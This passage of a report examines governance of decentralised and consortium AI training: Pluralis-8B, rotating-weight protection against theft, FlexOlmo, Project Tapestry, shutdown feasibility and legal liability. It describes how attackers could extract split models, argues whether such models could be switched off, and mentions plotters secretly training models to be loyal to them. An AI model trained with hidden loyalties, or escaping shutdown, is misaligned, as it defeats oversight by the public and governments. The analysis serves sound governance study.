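and the receiver recovers X = C Uᵀ + P. The recovery is exact because the layers cannot add anything outside the subspace. The restriction does leave the model with fewer free weights: 8.6 billion, where an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion. With this compression, Ramasinghe and colleagues trained models over links of 80 megabits a second and matched the learning progress of a data centre with links of 100 gigabits a second.

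Pluralis-8B has 32 layers in seven stages. Many machines, called workers, hold copies of the same stage, and training goes like this:

1. A program called a trainer, which holds no weights, sends a text to a worker in the first stage.
2. The worker runs its layers and returns the compressed activations. The trainer forwards them to a worker in the next stage, favouring fast machines, and continues until the last stage computes the loss.
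3. The trainer sends the gradients back along the same route. Each worker keeps the gradient for its own layers.
4. Once the workers in a stage have processed 2,048 texts between them, each adjusts its copy using its own gradients.
5. Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage average 5 per cent of their weights, so each weight has its turn once in 400 steps.

The averaging runs in the background, and by the time the result arrives, a worker has trained further. Simply copying in the average would erase that progress. The worker therefore adds only the difference between the average θ̄ and the weights θ* that it had sent:

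θ ← θ + (θ̄ − θ*)

As a result, the copies of a stage are never quite identical. With 8 copies of the first stage, 16 of the last and about 16 of each stage in between, a text could take any of about 134 million routes through the stages, each a slightly different model. The averaging keeps the differences small, so a test of one route is good evidence about the others. But a court that ordered someone to hand over "the weights" during training would have to specify which copies it meant.

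### The run of May and June 2026

Pluralis had already trained a model with 7.5 billion weights in public, in a 2025 run called Node0. Node0's workers had to exchange compressed gradients before every step, so slow connections delayed all of them. Pluralis-8B, which used background averaging instead, ran from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and processed 500 billion tokens.

Pluralis used much less powerful hardware than Covenant AI. A contributor needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM and a download speed of 200 megabits a second. Pluralis excluded nearly all data-centre chips to make the test harder, and 55 per cent of the 330 participating machines used one of two types of gaming card. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone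 intervening.

For the same nominal computing capacity, the network processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. The whole run took 3.1 × 10²² operations, about half as many as INTELLECT-1 and a sixteenth as many as Covenant-72B. This is evidence that gaming cards can train a split model, but not yet that they can train a large one.

Avraham and colleagues judge the result by its training loss, which ended at 2.41. A comparison model on a dedicated cluster did slightly better, but it ran for only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. It also had the same restriction on its layers, so the comparison shows how much unreliable machines and slow links raised the loss, but not whether the compression did too.

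A central server, the Authorizer, controlled which machines could join, although Pluralis calls the run "permissionless". It checked each machine's hardware, verified that its software was unmodified and assigned it to a stage. It allowed about 60 contributors at a time. Of 612 applicants, counted by internet address, 404 never got in. Admitted machines received a digital credential that soon expired, so Pluralis could expel a machine by refusing to renew its credential. Only Pluralis's own machines did the averaging. The company also supplied all the workers in the first and last stages, which all text had to pass through. It could have stopped the run by switching off the eight machines in the first stage. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and say their goal is a protocol without central orchestration.

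### Whether anyone can extract the whole model

Pluralis wants to withhold the weights from its participants for commercial reasons. If anyone could copy the model, nobody would pay to use it, and contributors would never recover the cost of training. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long had promised guaranteed access to base models. The later plan keeps the code and data open but lets people use the model only through the network, for a fee, with contributors sharing the revenue.

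Pluralis had the full weights of Pluralis-8B, because it had machines in all seven stages and these saved copies of the weights to cloud storage every 500 steps. For this model, the claim by Avraham and colleagues that "no single party ever possesses the full weights" is therefore true only of outsiders, who could join just the five middle stages. An outsider with a machine in each of those could have collected 20 of the 32 layers, but would have had to train replacements for the other 12.

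A network that opened every stage would need another defence, because an attacker could join, copy one stage, leave, and return under a new name until they had copied them all. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeatedly changing the stages so that copies taken at different times do not work together. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next by 2, which makes 12. If the first stage's factor is doubled to 12 and the second's is halved to 1, the product is still 12. But an attacker who combines the old first stage (6) with the new second stage (1) gets 6 instead of 12.

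The real method does this with matrices. Let A be the last matrix of one stage and B the first matrix of the next. The stages pick a random invertible matrix Q and set

A ← A Q and B ← Q⁻¹ B

The product A Q Q⁻¹ B equals A B, so the model's answers stay the same. Both stages then delete Q and repeat the procedure with a new one, for example every 30 seconds. To join two pieces stolen at different times, a thief would have to know the product of all the Qs used in between.

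Long and colleagues estimate how much this helps. Let p be the attacker's share of all machines, r the number of copies of each stage, s the number of stages and t the number of time intervals. As long as the results are small, the attacker's chance of collecting a usable model is roughly

(p r t)^s without the changes, and (t − 2)(3 p r)^s with them.

With seven stages, an attacker who stays twice as long is 128 times as likely to succeed in the unprotected network, but only about twice as likely in the protected one.

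The method appears to have little effect on model quality or training time. After 10,000 changes, models with 0.5 and 1 billion weights predicted text as well as before, provided the computer kept a high-precision copy. Making the changes during training added 1.6 per cent to the training time and did not affect the quality of three small GPT-2 models.

The team also tested whether a thief could repair a stolen model. They joined layers from different points in the training of a Llama model with 1 billion weights. The result had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Further training brought this down to 20, but took at least 60 per cent of the computation needed to reach the same level from scratch. Every layer in this test was a separate stage. Pluralis-8B has four to six layers in each stage and so fewer mismatched joins, which might make repair easier.

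An attacker could get around the defence in two ways. If the network processes the same text at both times, the attacker can compare the activations and calculate the missing product directly, with very little computation. Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent. The other way is to hold a copy of every stage at the same moment, when all the pieces still fit together. The paper assumes that an attacker will probably have fewer machines than the model has stages, which is reasonable for a model with a hundred stages but not for one with seven. If the network placed machines at random, an attacker with seven of them would have a 0.6 per cent chance of covering all seven stages. After 100 attempts under new names, the chance of at least one success would be 46 per cent. The network could restrict each participant to one stage, but it would then have to detect when one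 person was using several names.

These experiments were all simulations on a single machine, and the security estimates assume that most participants are honest. Avraham and colleagues do not report using the changes in Pluralis-8B, which also used a different optimiser from the training tests. Pluralis has good evidence that pieces of a model from different times are hard to combine, but it has not shown that a live network can stop a determined group from obtaining its model.

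### How FlexOlmo joins separately trained modules

Ai2 divided its model for a different reason. Hospitals, banks and publishers hold text that would improve a language model, but the law or their own interests may prevent them from sharing it. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets each owner train on its own premises and contribute only the result.

FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a model in which some blocks exist in several versions, called experts. A small component, the router, decides which of them process each token. Developers normally train all the experts and the router together on all the data. In FlexOlmo each owner works alone:

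1. Every owner receives the same public model, which Ai2 has trained on public text.
2. The owner makes two copies of the blocks that will serve as experts. It freezes one copy, along with the rest of the public model, and trains the other on its private data. This second copy is the owner's module.
3. The owner also trains a list of numbers, rᵢ, that describes which text suits its module. The list starts as an average over documents from the private dataset.
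4. Whoever assembles the final model puts the modules side by side and stacks their lists to form the router. No joint training is necessary.
5. For each token x, the router gives every module the score rᵢ · x, picks the k modules with the highest scores and combines their outputs:

y = Σ softmax(rᵢ · x) Mᵢ(x)

where Mᵢ(x) is the output of module i, and softmax turns the scores into shares.

The frozen copy in step 2 makes the modules compatible. When the team let each owner continue training the public model without a frozen copy, the resulting models became too different to combine. In FlexOlmo, each module learns to work alongside the same public expert, so the modules also work with one another. Private modules are never trained together, however, so the router might choose badly between them. Shi and colleagues therefore bias the router slightly against each private module, so that it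 chooses one only when that module clearly suits the text better than the public expert does.

The FlexOlmo paper tested models with up to 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion were active for any token, on 31 tasks. The seven private datasets were news, creative writing, computer code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The combined model scored 41 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the public model alone. This is partly because it had seen more data, so other comparisons reveal more about the method. FlexOlmo beat earlier ways of merging separately trained models by 10.1 per cent on average. It also beat an ordinary mixture of experts trained with the same amount of computation and access to all the data at once.

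Ai2 simulated the data owners in this experiment. It assembled all seven datasets itself, mostly from text that was or had been publicly available, and trained all the modules. The results show that separate training works technically, but not whether competing institutions would agree on a public model, a schedule and a party to assemble the parts.

To withdraw a contribution, the assembler deletes the module and removes its list of numbers from the router. Nothing else in the model has learned from the owner's data, so nothing needs retraining. There is a small exception if the assembler chose to fine-tune the router on public documents that resemble the private ones. The router would then keep a trace of which documents the owner's data had pointed to, though none of the private text.

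An owner can withdraw a module only if the assembler cooperates, and only from copies the assembler controls. Ai2 published a FlexOlmo model for anyone to download. If one of its modules had come from a hospital, the hospital could ask Ai2 to remove it from future versions, but it could not make people who had already downloaded the model delete their copies. Someone who has the module may also be able to recover some of the text it was trained on. Owners can reduce this risk with differential privacy, a training technique that limits how much any one document can affect the weights.

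### What an overseer could do with each

The table compares Pluralis-8B with the fully open network that Pluralis hopes to build, and with FlexOlmo:

| | Pluralis-8B | A network with changing weights and no central party | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test the model's answers? | Pluralis | Anyone with access to the network | The assembler |
| Who can examine all the weights? | Pluralis | Nobody, unless participants from every stage cooperate | The assembler |
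| Who can delete one contribution? | Nobody, short of retraining from an earlier copy | Nobody | The assembler |
| Who can hand over the model? | Pluralis | Participants from every stage, acting together | The assembler |
| Who can change the model? | Pluralis | Participants who agree on new software or more training | The assembler, and each owner for its own module |
| Who can withdraw it from use? | Pluralis | All the holders of any one stage | The assembler, until it publishes the weights |

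Deleting a contribution means different things in Pluralis and FlexOlmo. Pluralis's contributors lend machines and train on public text the company chose, so they have little reason to want their updates removed. Once averaging has mixed an update into the shared weights, nobody can separate it out. If a saboteur had damaged Pluralis-8B, the company would have had to retrain from a copy saved before the attack.

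FlexOlmo makes it much easier to find the source of a flaw, because an inspector can switch off one module at a time and see whether the problem disappears. With Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, the inspector would need a second training run without the suspected site. But testing each module alone is not enough to approve the whole model. Shi and colleagues found tasks on which no single private dataset improved the public model, while several modules together improved it considerably. Modules might combine to produce a dangerous ability in the same way. An inspector could test all 128 possible combinations of seven private modules, but with thirty modules there are over a billion.

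An order to change a model would also work differently. FlexOlmo's assembler can replace one module without changing the others. In a network without a central party, an inspector could query the model and find a fault, but would have nobody to order to correct it. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help those who want to run harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". They suggest that a varied group of participants should monitor the model and enforce rules for its use, but those participants would earn money from the same use they are supposed to restrict.

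### The argument that nobody could switch it off

The worry that such a model would have no off switch dates from *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), an early paper by Pluralis's Alexander Long. Kryś and colleagues also list the loss of the ability to shut a model down among the risks of decentralised training. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Ordinary participants cannot store a large model, so an open network has to divide it among them.
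2. The network keeps several copies of each part, so it survives when any one participant leaves.
3. No participant has authority over the others, and they live under many different governments.
4. Participants earn money as long as people use the model, so they will not stop voluntarily.
5. If the model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can therefore switch it off.

Dividing a model makes it easier to disable. To get rid of a model like Covenant-72B, a government would have to find every copy, whereas a divided model stops working once every copy of any one stage is gone. In a network the size of Pluralis-8B, a government would have to remove 8 to 16 of about 100 machines, though it would first have to find out which machines hold which stage.

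The network could rebuild a lost stage from a saved copy. But if it uses Pluralis's changing weights, an old copy soon stops working with the neighbouring stages, so the network would have to save all the stages at the same moment. Anyone able to read all those files would have the whole model. Backups would therefore make the model harder to destroy but easier to steal, unless the network's designers can divide them among people who will not collude.

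The claim about authority has been false of every network so far. Pluralis could refuse credentials, three keys could pause Bittensor, and Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralised training protocol in 2025. That may change, because Pluralis and others are trying to remove the remaining central parts.

No network has yet shown that it can keep participants by selling access to a model. Bittensor's tokens fell in value after Covenant AI left, which suggests that such financial incentives are fragile. A government could also pressure the companies that process customers' payments.

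Others reply that published weights have no off switch either. Pluralis-8B would take about 17 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a published copy could run offline on a single gaming graphics card. A divided model is easier to shut down because it needs at least one reachable machine for each stage. However, published weights are easier to examine, so researchers can search them for hidden flaws and develop defences against those flaws.

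Another reply is that running a large model takes scarce hardware. At 16 bits per weight, one copy of a trillion-weight model fills 2,000 gigabytes, or 84 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, and running it takes further memory. Serving many customers would take many such sets of cards. Splitting a model across a network can also make it slow. Long and colleagues cite Petals, a network that divides models among volunteers' machines and reached 6 tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model. This is too slow for a popular service, but a small group with a harmful purpose might tolerate it. Scarce hardware limits how many people such a network can serve and how large its model can be, but it does little to stop a few people from running a medium-sized model.

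A model can be shut down most reliably during training, while a company still admits the machines and merges their work. Pluralis could have stopped the Pluralis-8B run on any day. But it aims to build a protocol that runs without the company. If it succeeds, a government that wants to keep the option of a shutdown will have to have secured it beforehand, for instance by requiring Pluralis to keep control of admission and a complete, readable copy of the weights. Pluralis could not do this and keep its promise that no single party ever holds the model.

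## A consortium of institutions: Project Tapestry and plans for joint government projects

In consortium training, named institutions share control under an agreement and can hold one another to it, whereas Pluralis wants its network to run without anyone in charge. Project Tapestry applies consortium training to general-purpose language models. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations, launched the project in April 2026 and recruited the AI researcher Yann LeCun as chief science adviser.

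Project Tapestry is for countries and institutions that want AI under their own control, often called "sovereign AI". About 30 researchers and partners met in Paris in May 2026 to plan it. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), the chief architect, Christopher Nguyễn, told them that such countries have two unattractive options: depend on a closed model from a foreign company, or build their own and risk that few people use it because it is weaker. Under Tapestry, the partners would build one strong model together, and each could adapt it.

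### The "N+1" design

*Consortium Training* (Wampler, 2026) calls the design "N+1". A central node would coordinate training across tens of "sovereign nodes", which are sites that belong to countries or institutions. Training would run in cycles much like DiLoCo's rounds, but with an added review. Each site would train the shared base model on its own data and machines and return only its update. The central node would review the updates, merge those it accepts into the base model, and send the new version to all sites.

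A partner can also turn the base into its own model, for example by fine-tuning it for its language and laws. The partner owns this "sovereign derivative" and does not have to send it back.

Tapestry's sites differ from one another much more than Google's do, with different owners, hardware and data, and some cannot legally send their data abroad. Workshop participants discussed four kinds of data: open data that anyone may share, data that the consortium may train on but not pass on, data that stays on local machines while updates leave, and data that a partner uses only for its own derivative. The promise that no data moves therefore covers only some of the data that would be used to train the model.

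The claims about authority also need qualifying. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), the project's main page, describes training "with no single authority over the run" but also lists "centralized technical integration" as a design principle. Whoever runs that integration decides, at least in practice, which updates count, as Covenant AI's validator did. Members can share that power only if the consortium controls the integration.

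The project's programmers have begun to write limits on the power of individual members into the software. Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Repo Guide* describes a demonstration with a tiny model, in which an update must reach a minimum quality and a rule against "capture" adjusts how much each participant counts. To see what such a rule might do, let Δₖ be the update from site k and wₖ its share of the merge. The new base is then

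θ ← θ − Σₖ wₖ Δₖ, with Σₖ wₖ = 1

Suppose that three sites take part and one of them has 80 per cent of the training text. If shares follow the amount of text, this site gets a share of 0.8 and dominates the model. A cap of 0.4 would leave 0.6 for the other two, but the model would learn less from the largest collection of text, which may also be the best. A cap also gives a large member a reason to enter several of its subsidiaries as separate sites, so it works only if the consortium checks who owns its members. With two sites, a cap can do very little, because at least one must have a share of half or more.

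### What the first milestone found

On 1 September 2026 the project completed Milestone Zero, two experiments at four sites. In one, India's BharatGen trained jointly with Monash University in Australia. The other linked Sydney and Virginia. The sites exchanged only weights, and each kept its training data. BharatGen is a non-profit consortium of AI laboratories at nine Indian institutes. Mint's *India must build foundational AI models or risk becoming a mere consumer* reports that it received a government grant of 1,058.82 crore rupees (roughly $120 million).

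The AI Alliance published unfavourable results as well as good ones. With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. This drop is surprisingly large, given how well the original DiLoCo worked with rare merges. Perhaps the Tapestry sites' data differed so much that their copies of the model drifted far apart between merges, or perhaps there were too few merges for the outer optimiser to work well. It is hard to choose between these explanations because the alliance did not state in its summary which measure became a third worse.

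Unequal hardware caused another problem. The Indian site had more chips and a better network connection than the Australian site at Monash, so it finished its data first. It merged only a couple of Monash's updates and therefore learned little from them. A faster site could wait, leaving its chips idle, or the project could give slower sites less text in each cycle. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo gives less weight to updates from slow learners, which suits a company that cares only about the final model. But in a consortium, the slow site may belong to the country whose language the model most needs to learn.

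Connections also failed during the experiments. When a partner dropped out, the remaining site continued from the last update it had received, and no site waited for another longer than a set limit. The experiments are useful evidence that institutions with ordinary networks can work together, but each involved only two sites, so they are weak evidence of how thirty would behave.

In the most awkward result, further training on culturally specific text changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. Contributors ran tests of this kind on Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model with 4 billion weights. The AI Alliance nevertheless wrote in its 1 October release, *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026), that teams had "demonstrated cultural alignment" for India and Vietnam, although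 its own findings support a weaker claim. If local training mostly changes survey answers, the values in the base model carry over into every country's derivative, and control over the base matters more than the N+1 design suggests.

The milestone summary doesn't give the sizes of the jointly trained models, or compare them with ordinary training on all the data in one place or with what each site could have achieved alone. An institution deciding whether to join would care most about the last comparison, since joining makes sense only if the common model is better than its own. The project's launch page, *Project Tapestry* (2026), cites earlier research as proof that training across the world can match ordinary training. Google's results support this for models of up to 9 billion weights, but one company controlled all the data and hardware there. Tapestry has shown that institutions in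 different countries can exchange weights and keep a run going, but it is still unknown whether they get a better model by doing so.

The next milestone, planned for September to November 2026, should move from two sites to many. The project hopes to train a small model from scratch by the end of the year. It would attempt a leading model in summer 2027 at the earliest, if the partners can find enough computing power, data and money. Membership is also not yet settled. India Education Diary's *Monash joins global alliance to advance sovereign and trustworthy AI* (2026) announced Monash's membership in October, after the university took part in the experiment. Vietnam's government has affirmed that it intends to work with the project on a national model, but this does not commit it to providing chips or data.

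### Why data can leak even if it stays at home

According to the launch page, "Data locality is enforced by design, not by agreement." Under this design, a hospital doesn't send its records to anyone, but it does send weights trained on them, and those weights can contain text from the records.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They had GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, generate hundreds of thousands of passages, picked out 1,800 to which the model seemed to assign unusually high probability, and searched for the originals. Of these, 604 were word-for-word copies from the training data, and some contained names, telephone numbers and addresses. The team needed access only to the model, not to the data. In Tapestry every site receives the merged base, so any member could try to extract any other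 member's text in the same way, and so could the public once the model is released.

A site's update may reveal more than the merged model, since it reflects that site's data alone. Training for hundreds of steps mixes the effects of many documents, which makes it harder to reconstruct any of them but does not rule it out. *Project Tapestry*, the AI Alliance's technical website for the project, lists leakage from updates among the problems for the project's security and privacy work group. The group's list also includes secure aggregation, a way to merge updates without seeing the individual ones. In the simplest version, two sites with updates Δ₁ and Δ₂ agree on a random list of numbers r. One sends Δ₁ + r and the other sends Δ₂ − r. Each message looks like noise, but the centre can add them to get Δ₁ + Δ₂.

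Secure aggregation hides each site's update from the centre, but not always from the other sites. In a run with two sites, each can subtract its own update from the sum to obtain its partner's. With thirty sites, 29 would have to collude to obtain the remaining site's update. Secure aggregation also conflicts with Tapestry's plan to check individual updates. Wampler told the Paris workshop that the project needs to review these updates, record them, and roll them back if necessary, much as maintainers of open-source software do with changes to code. Reviewers cannot examine an update that is hidden from them. For each type of data, the partners will have to choose between secure aggregation and review, or run the review inside protected hardware that the reviewers cannot look into.

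Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the weights, whoever has them. At a June 2026 event in New York, Wampler named the memorising of private data as one of the hard problems, and the AI Alliance pointed to a training method by Abadi and colleagues (2016) that addresses it. In ordinary training, a single unusual document can have a large effect on the gradient. The method shrinks each document's gradient gᵢ to a maximum length C, and then adds random noise to the sum for a batch of B documents:

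g = (1/B) × ( Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise )

The noise grows in proportion to C, so that it can cover up the presence or absence of any one document. The guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, which differ in a single document. For every set S of possible models, the training procedure M must satisfy

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a tiny number and ε is the privacy loss. If ε is 1, adding a document makes any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. An attacker who studies the model can then learn little about whether the document was there. If ε is 8, the factor is nearly 3,000 and the formal guarantee means much less.

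A consortium that adopts the method has to decide what counts as one document. If a patient appears in 50 files, the privacy loss for that patient can be up to 50 times as large. A seemingly safe ε of 0.1 per file can become 5 for the patient, which raises the factor e^ε from about 1.1 to 148. If a country protected its whole dataset in this way, the model would have to come out nearly the same whether or not the country took part, so the country would have little reason to join.

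The noise also makes the model worse, especially on rare material, where it has few examples to learn from. This is a particular problem for Tapestry, whose main attraction is that its model would learn languages and fields that other models cover poorly. The project could use differential privacy only for the most sensitive data and train on the rest normally.

A site can test whether these protections work by planting invented sentences in its private data, such as a fictitious patient with a random identity number, and checking after training whether the model completes them. If it does, real records are probably at risk too. Even if it doesn't, a different prompt might still bring them out. Only the site can search the model's answers for its real records, because nobody else may see them. The site therefore has to run this test before it sends the update, and the other members have to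 trust its result or send an auditor.

Some data may be better left out of the weights. At the same event Ronnie Falcon of OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, proposed that AI systems should query the owners' collections when a user asks a question. The owner could refuse a query or stop answering at any time. OpenMined is building such a system for 70 news organisations in Indonesia. This approach gives owners much more control than training does, but the model retains nothing from the collection, so querying would not help it become fluent in a neglected language.

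### Decisions that a consortium has to assign

A company can settle most disputes about a training run in a meeting. A consortium needs to agree beforehand who decides, since its members may have opposing interests by the time a problem comes up. Tapestry's public plans up to October 2026 contain clear principles for several of these decisions but few procedures:

| Decision | What the plans provide | What the members still have to agree |
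|---|---|---|
| Admission | An open invitation to contributors of data, chips or expertise | Who approves a member, and who can expel one |
| Data standards | Contributors describe the origin, licence, privacy status and permitted uses of their data | Who checks the description if the data may not leave the site |
| Merging | Review and merging at the centre, with a record of past versions | Who reviews, and how much each site counts |
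| Safety tests | A work group to define the necessary evidence | Who can stop a run or a release because of the results |
| Release | An open base model | When it comes out, and what happens if it fails a test |
| Exit | A right to leave, and to keep one's data and derivatives | What happens to the member's earlier updates |
| Disputes | A work group on governance and participation | Who has the last word |

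The project's eight work groups are provisional, according to its technical website. Their tasks include choosing the first base model, setting rules for data and designing the decision process. A first version of the data requirements exists, and the next milestone is supposed to turn it into a framework that partners can sign. Ownership is the most settled part of the plans so far. Partners keep their data and computing power, and fully own what they build on the base model.

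The plans for the governing body are less detailed. In its launch announcement, the AI Alliance (2026) wrote that its nonprofit research organisation would host the project and that representatives of "major contributing organizations" would form the board. If "major" refers to chips or money, the richest members will govern, and the countries with the rarest data may have no seat. The announcement also describes the host as a 501(c)(3), an American charity exempt from tax, but the AI Alliance notes on its website that its application for this status is pending. The delay is routine, but large donors and public bodies often want such matters settled before they sign.

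The AI Alliance, as host, could also disagree with Tapestry's board. For projects that other organisations govern, the Alliance keeps the right to end or change its support at its own discretion. If it had the same right over Tapestry, it could stop hosting the project against the board's wishes. Nguyễn said in Paris that nobody should join and "then have things yanked from you" because somebody else changed strategy. He wants the architecture to prevent this, since contracts and policies can change. The architecture can ensure that each partner has a copy of the latest model, but not that anyone will fund the next one.

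Exit is easy to promise for data and hard to carry out for weights. FlexOlmo lets an owner withdraw a separate module, but in Tapestry's design all the updates end up in the same weights. Suppose a member leaves after ten cycles and wants its third update removed. If the centre has kept a record, it can undo the change:

θ′ = θ₁₀ + w Δ₃

But the other sites built on this update in cycles four to ten, so subtracting it leaves traces and may damage the model. As with Pluralis-8B, removing it completely means retraining from an earlier copy, in this case the base from before the third cycle. Hector Liu, who works on the K2 models, told the Paris workshop that developers should be able to trace each saved version of a model back to its training data, so that they can audit or remove a particular collection. With such records, Tapestry would know how far back to go, but it would still have to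 repeat the later cycles, so an exit rule should limit how many cycles a departing member can ask the others to redo.

A vote against releasing a model would be hard to enforce, because every site receives the full base in each cycle. With thirty sites, any of the thirty institutions could publish it despite the vote or have it stolen. The consortium could test each new base before sending it out, but this would slow down every cycle, and a dangerous ability might appear only after a site has trained the model further. Tapestry intends to publish its models anyway, and a small one poses little danger. For a leading model, the members would have to decide whether they trust each other with the weights long before they vote on release.

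### What governments have proposed to build together

Tapestry's founders fear that too few people will control AI, while many advocates of a joint government project fear that competing countries will build dangerous systems in a hurry. The advocates' plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made the most restrictive proposal, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Member states would jointly fund the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. A worldwide moratorium would stop everyone else, although work on narrow systems for particular tasks could continue. The consortium would put safety first, work under high security, and share the benefits among its members. The paper sets aside whether countries would agree to such a ban.

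MAGIC is poorly suited to training across many sites. Its security depends on few people having access to the weights, so it would most naturally use a single guarded facility, or a few under the same command. Members would then need strong rights over that facility, because the host country could seize it, along with the only advanced AI in the world. The ban would also have to cover hidden or scattered training runs, so MAGIC relies on being able to detect the kind of run that Tapestry, Covenant AI and Pluralis are learning to organise.

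People use "CERN for AI" to mean anything from an open European laboratory to a closed international project on dangerous systems. The original CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each member state one vote in its council, however much the state pays. Its founding treaty excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. An AI project that copied the publication rule would have to publish its model weights, so those who want a secure laboratory would have to drop that rule. CERN's accelerator is in one place, but some 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries store and analyse the data, which shows that a joint project can combine a central site with many others.

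Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that an international business is a better precedent than a physics laboratory, because AGI would have mainly commercial uses. Intelsat was founded in 1964 to build a worldwide system of communications satellites. Its members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to their investment, and each country's telephone authority or company usually owned the ground stations on its territory. Tapestry has a similar structure, with a shared base and national sites.

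Intelsat's voting rules show how a dominant member can accept partners without giving up control all at once. The United States began with 61 per cent of the votes. Important decisions required the votes of the largest member plus another 12.5 percentage points, so the United States could block any of them but needed allies to pass one. New rules in 1973 capped each member's share of the board's votes at 40 per cent. A motion could then pass with two thirds of the votes from at least four board members, or with the support of all but three board members, whatever their share. The United States could usually still block a motion under the first rule, because the other members held only 60 per cent of the votes, but nearly all of them acting together could overrule it under the second.

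Any member of a joint AI project who has the model's weights can copy them and leave, which no member of Intelsat could do with its satellites. Voting rights therefore mean little without rules on custody of the weights. Members could keep the weights encrypted and divide the key, so that, say, four of five countries have to take part before anyone can use them. Sastry and colleagues discuss a related idea for chips, in which several parties would have to consent before a risky training run could start. Shared control of this kind is easier to build for one facility with special hardware than for tens of sites that each need the full weights in memory to train.

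### Whether sharing control makes AI safer

LeCun argues for Tapestry on the grounds that AI is becoming part of the common infrastructure and should not belong to "a handful of private entities". Dependence also has practical risks, and a speaker at the New York event mentioned a recent suspension of access to the Fable model. A hospital or ministry that builds its services on a closed model can lose them because of a decision in another country. With Tapestry, it would at least keep the last version of the model and could run it on its own machines.

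*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more serious danger. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group that controlled the systems would no longer need anyone else's consent. Such a group, perhaps a company's leaders or a head of government, might secretly train the models to be loyal to it. A consortium makes this harder to the extent that several institutions can inspect the training and no member has better models than the others. To hide the models' loyalty, a plotter at the centre of the project would have to deceive or recruit reviewers who answer to other governments.

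This protection comes from shared authority, which sharing the computation doesn't guarantee. If one institution runs the centre and the others only send updates, the centre's staff can still change the base between cycles. The members need the right to inspect the centre's code and to repeat the merging themselves, which takes little computation compared with training. Tens of sites also give outsiders more places to insert something harmful. A consortium with a monopoly, like MAGIC, would concentrate more power in one institution than any company has now. Whether such a consortium is safer depends almost entirely on its voting rules and on who guards the building.

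Shared control can also leave nobody responsible for a task. Tapestry's design allows much of the safety work to happen locally, after a partner has received the base. Suppose the centre tests the base in English and approves it, and a partner then fine-tunes it to advise patients in another language. This can weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests. The partner may believe that the centre has tested for this, while the centre considers it the partner's job. According to the technical website, one group is responsible for finding ways to preserve safety when a model changes. But the consortium also has to name a person or body to sign off each model before use, regardless of how liability is later settled in law.

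Slow decisions are a danger too. If ten members must all agree to halt a run, and each has a 90 per cent chance of answering within a day, the consortium has only a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of reaching a decision that day, even if all of them favour a halt. It would do better to make stopping easier than starting. For example, any two members could be allowed to halt a run for two weeks, while continuing it or releasing a model would require a large majority. Members could abuse such a rule to delay a rival's project, so the same two should not be able to renew the halt on their own.

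A vote to halt also has to take effect at the sites. Like Google's learners, a Tapestry site keeps training when it loses contact with its partner, so the centre can't count on stopping local training by cutting off contact. The software could instead require new permission from the consortium for every cycle and stop without it. But whoever issues the permissions could then shut out a member for political or commercial reasons, the kind of capture Nguyễn wants the architecture to prevent. One compromise is to require permission only for the joint run and let partners keep using the models they already have. This would protect partners from being cut off, but the consortium could no longer stop one that kept training a dangerous model alone.

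## Who answers in law for a jointly trained model

Members of a consortium can agree who approves a model, but a regulator needs somebody to question, inspect and if necessary fine. Under the EU's AI Act this is the provider, and in California and New York it is the developer. Both terms are easy to apply when one company trains a model and harder when many parties do. The European Commission has briefly explained how it would treat a consortium. American courts have had to decide whom to hold responsible when an online organisation has no legal form, though in cases about cryptocurrency, not AI.

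### Providers and general-purpose models in the EU

The Act defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or "other body" that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even if it gives the model away (European Commission, *Article 3*). Placing on the market means supplying the model in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity". A provider can be based anywhere in the world, and a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act still covers providers outside the EU after it was amended in July 2026.

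A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. This is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn written prompts into images or video. However, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, no matter how much computation went into it, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold may be. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

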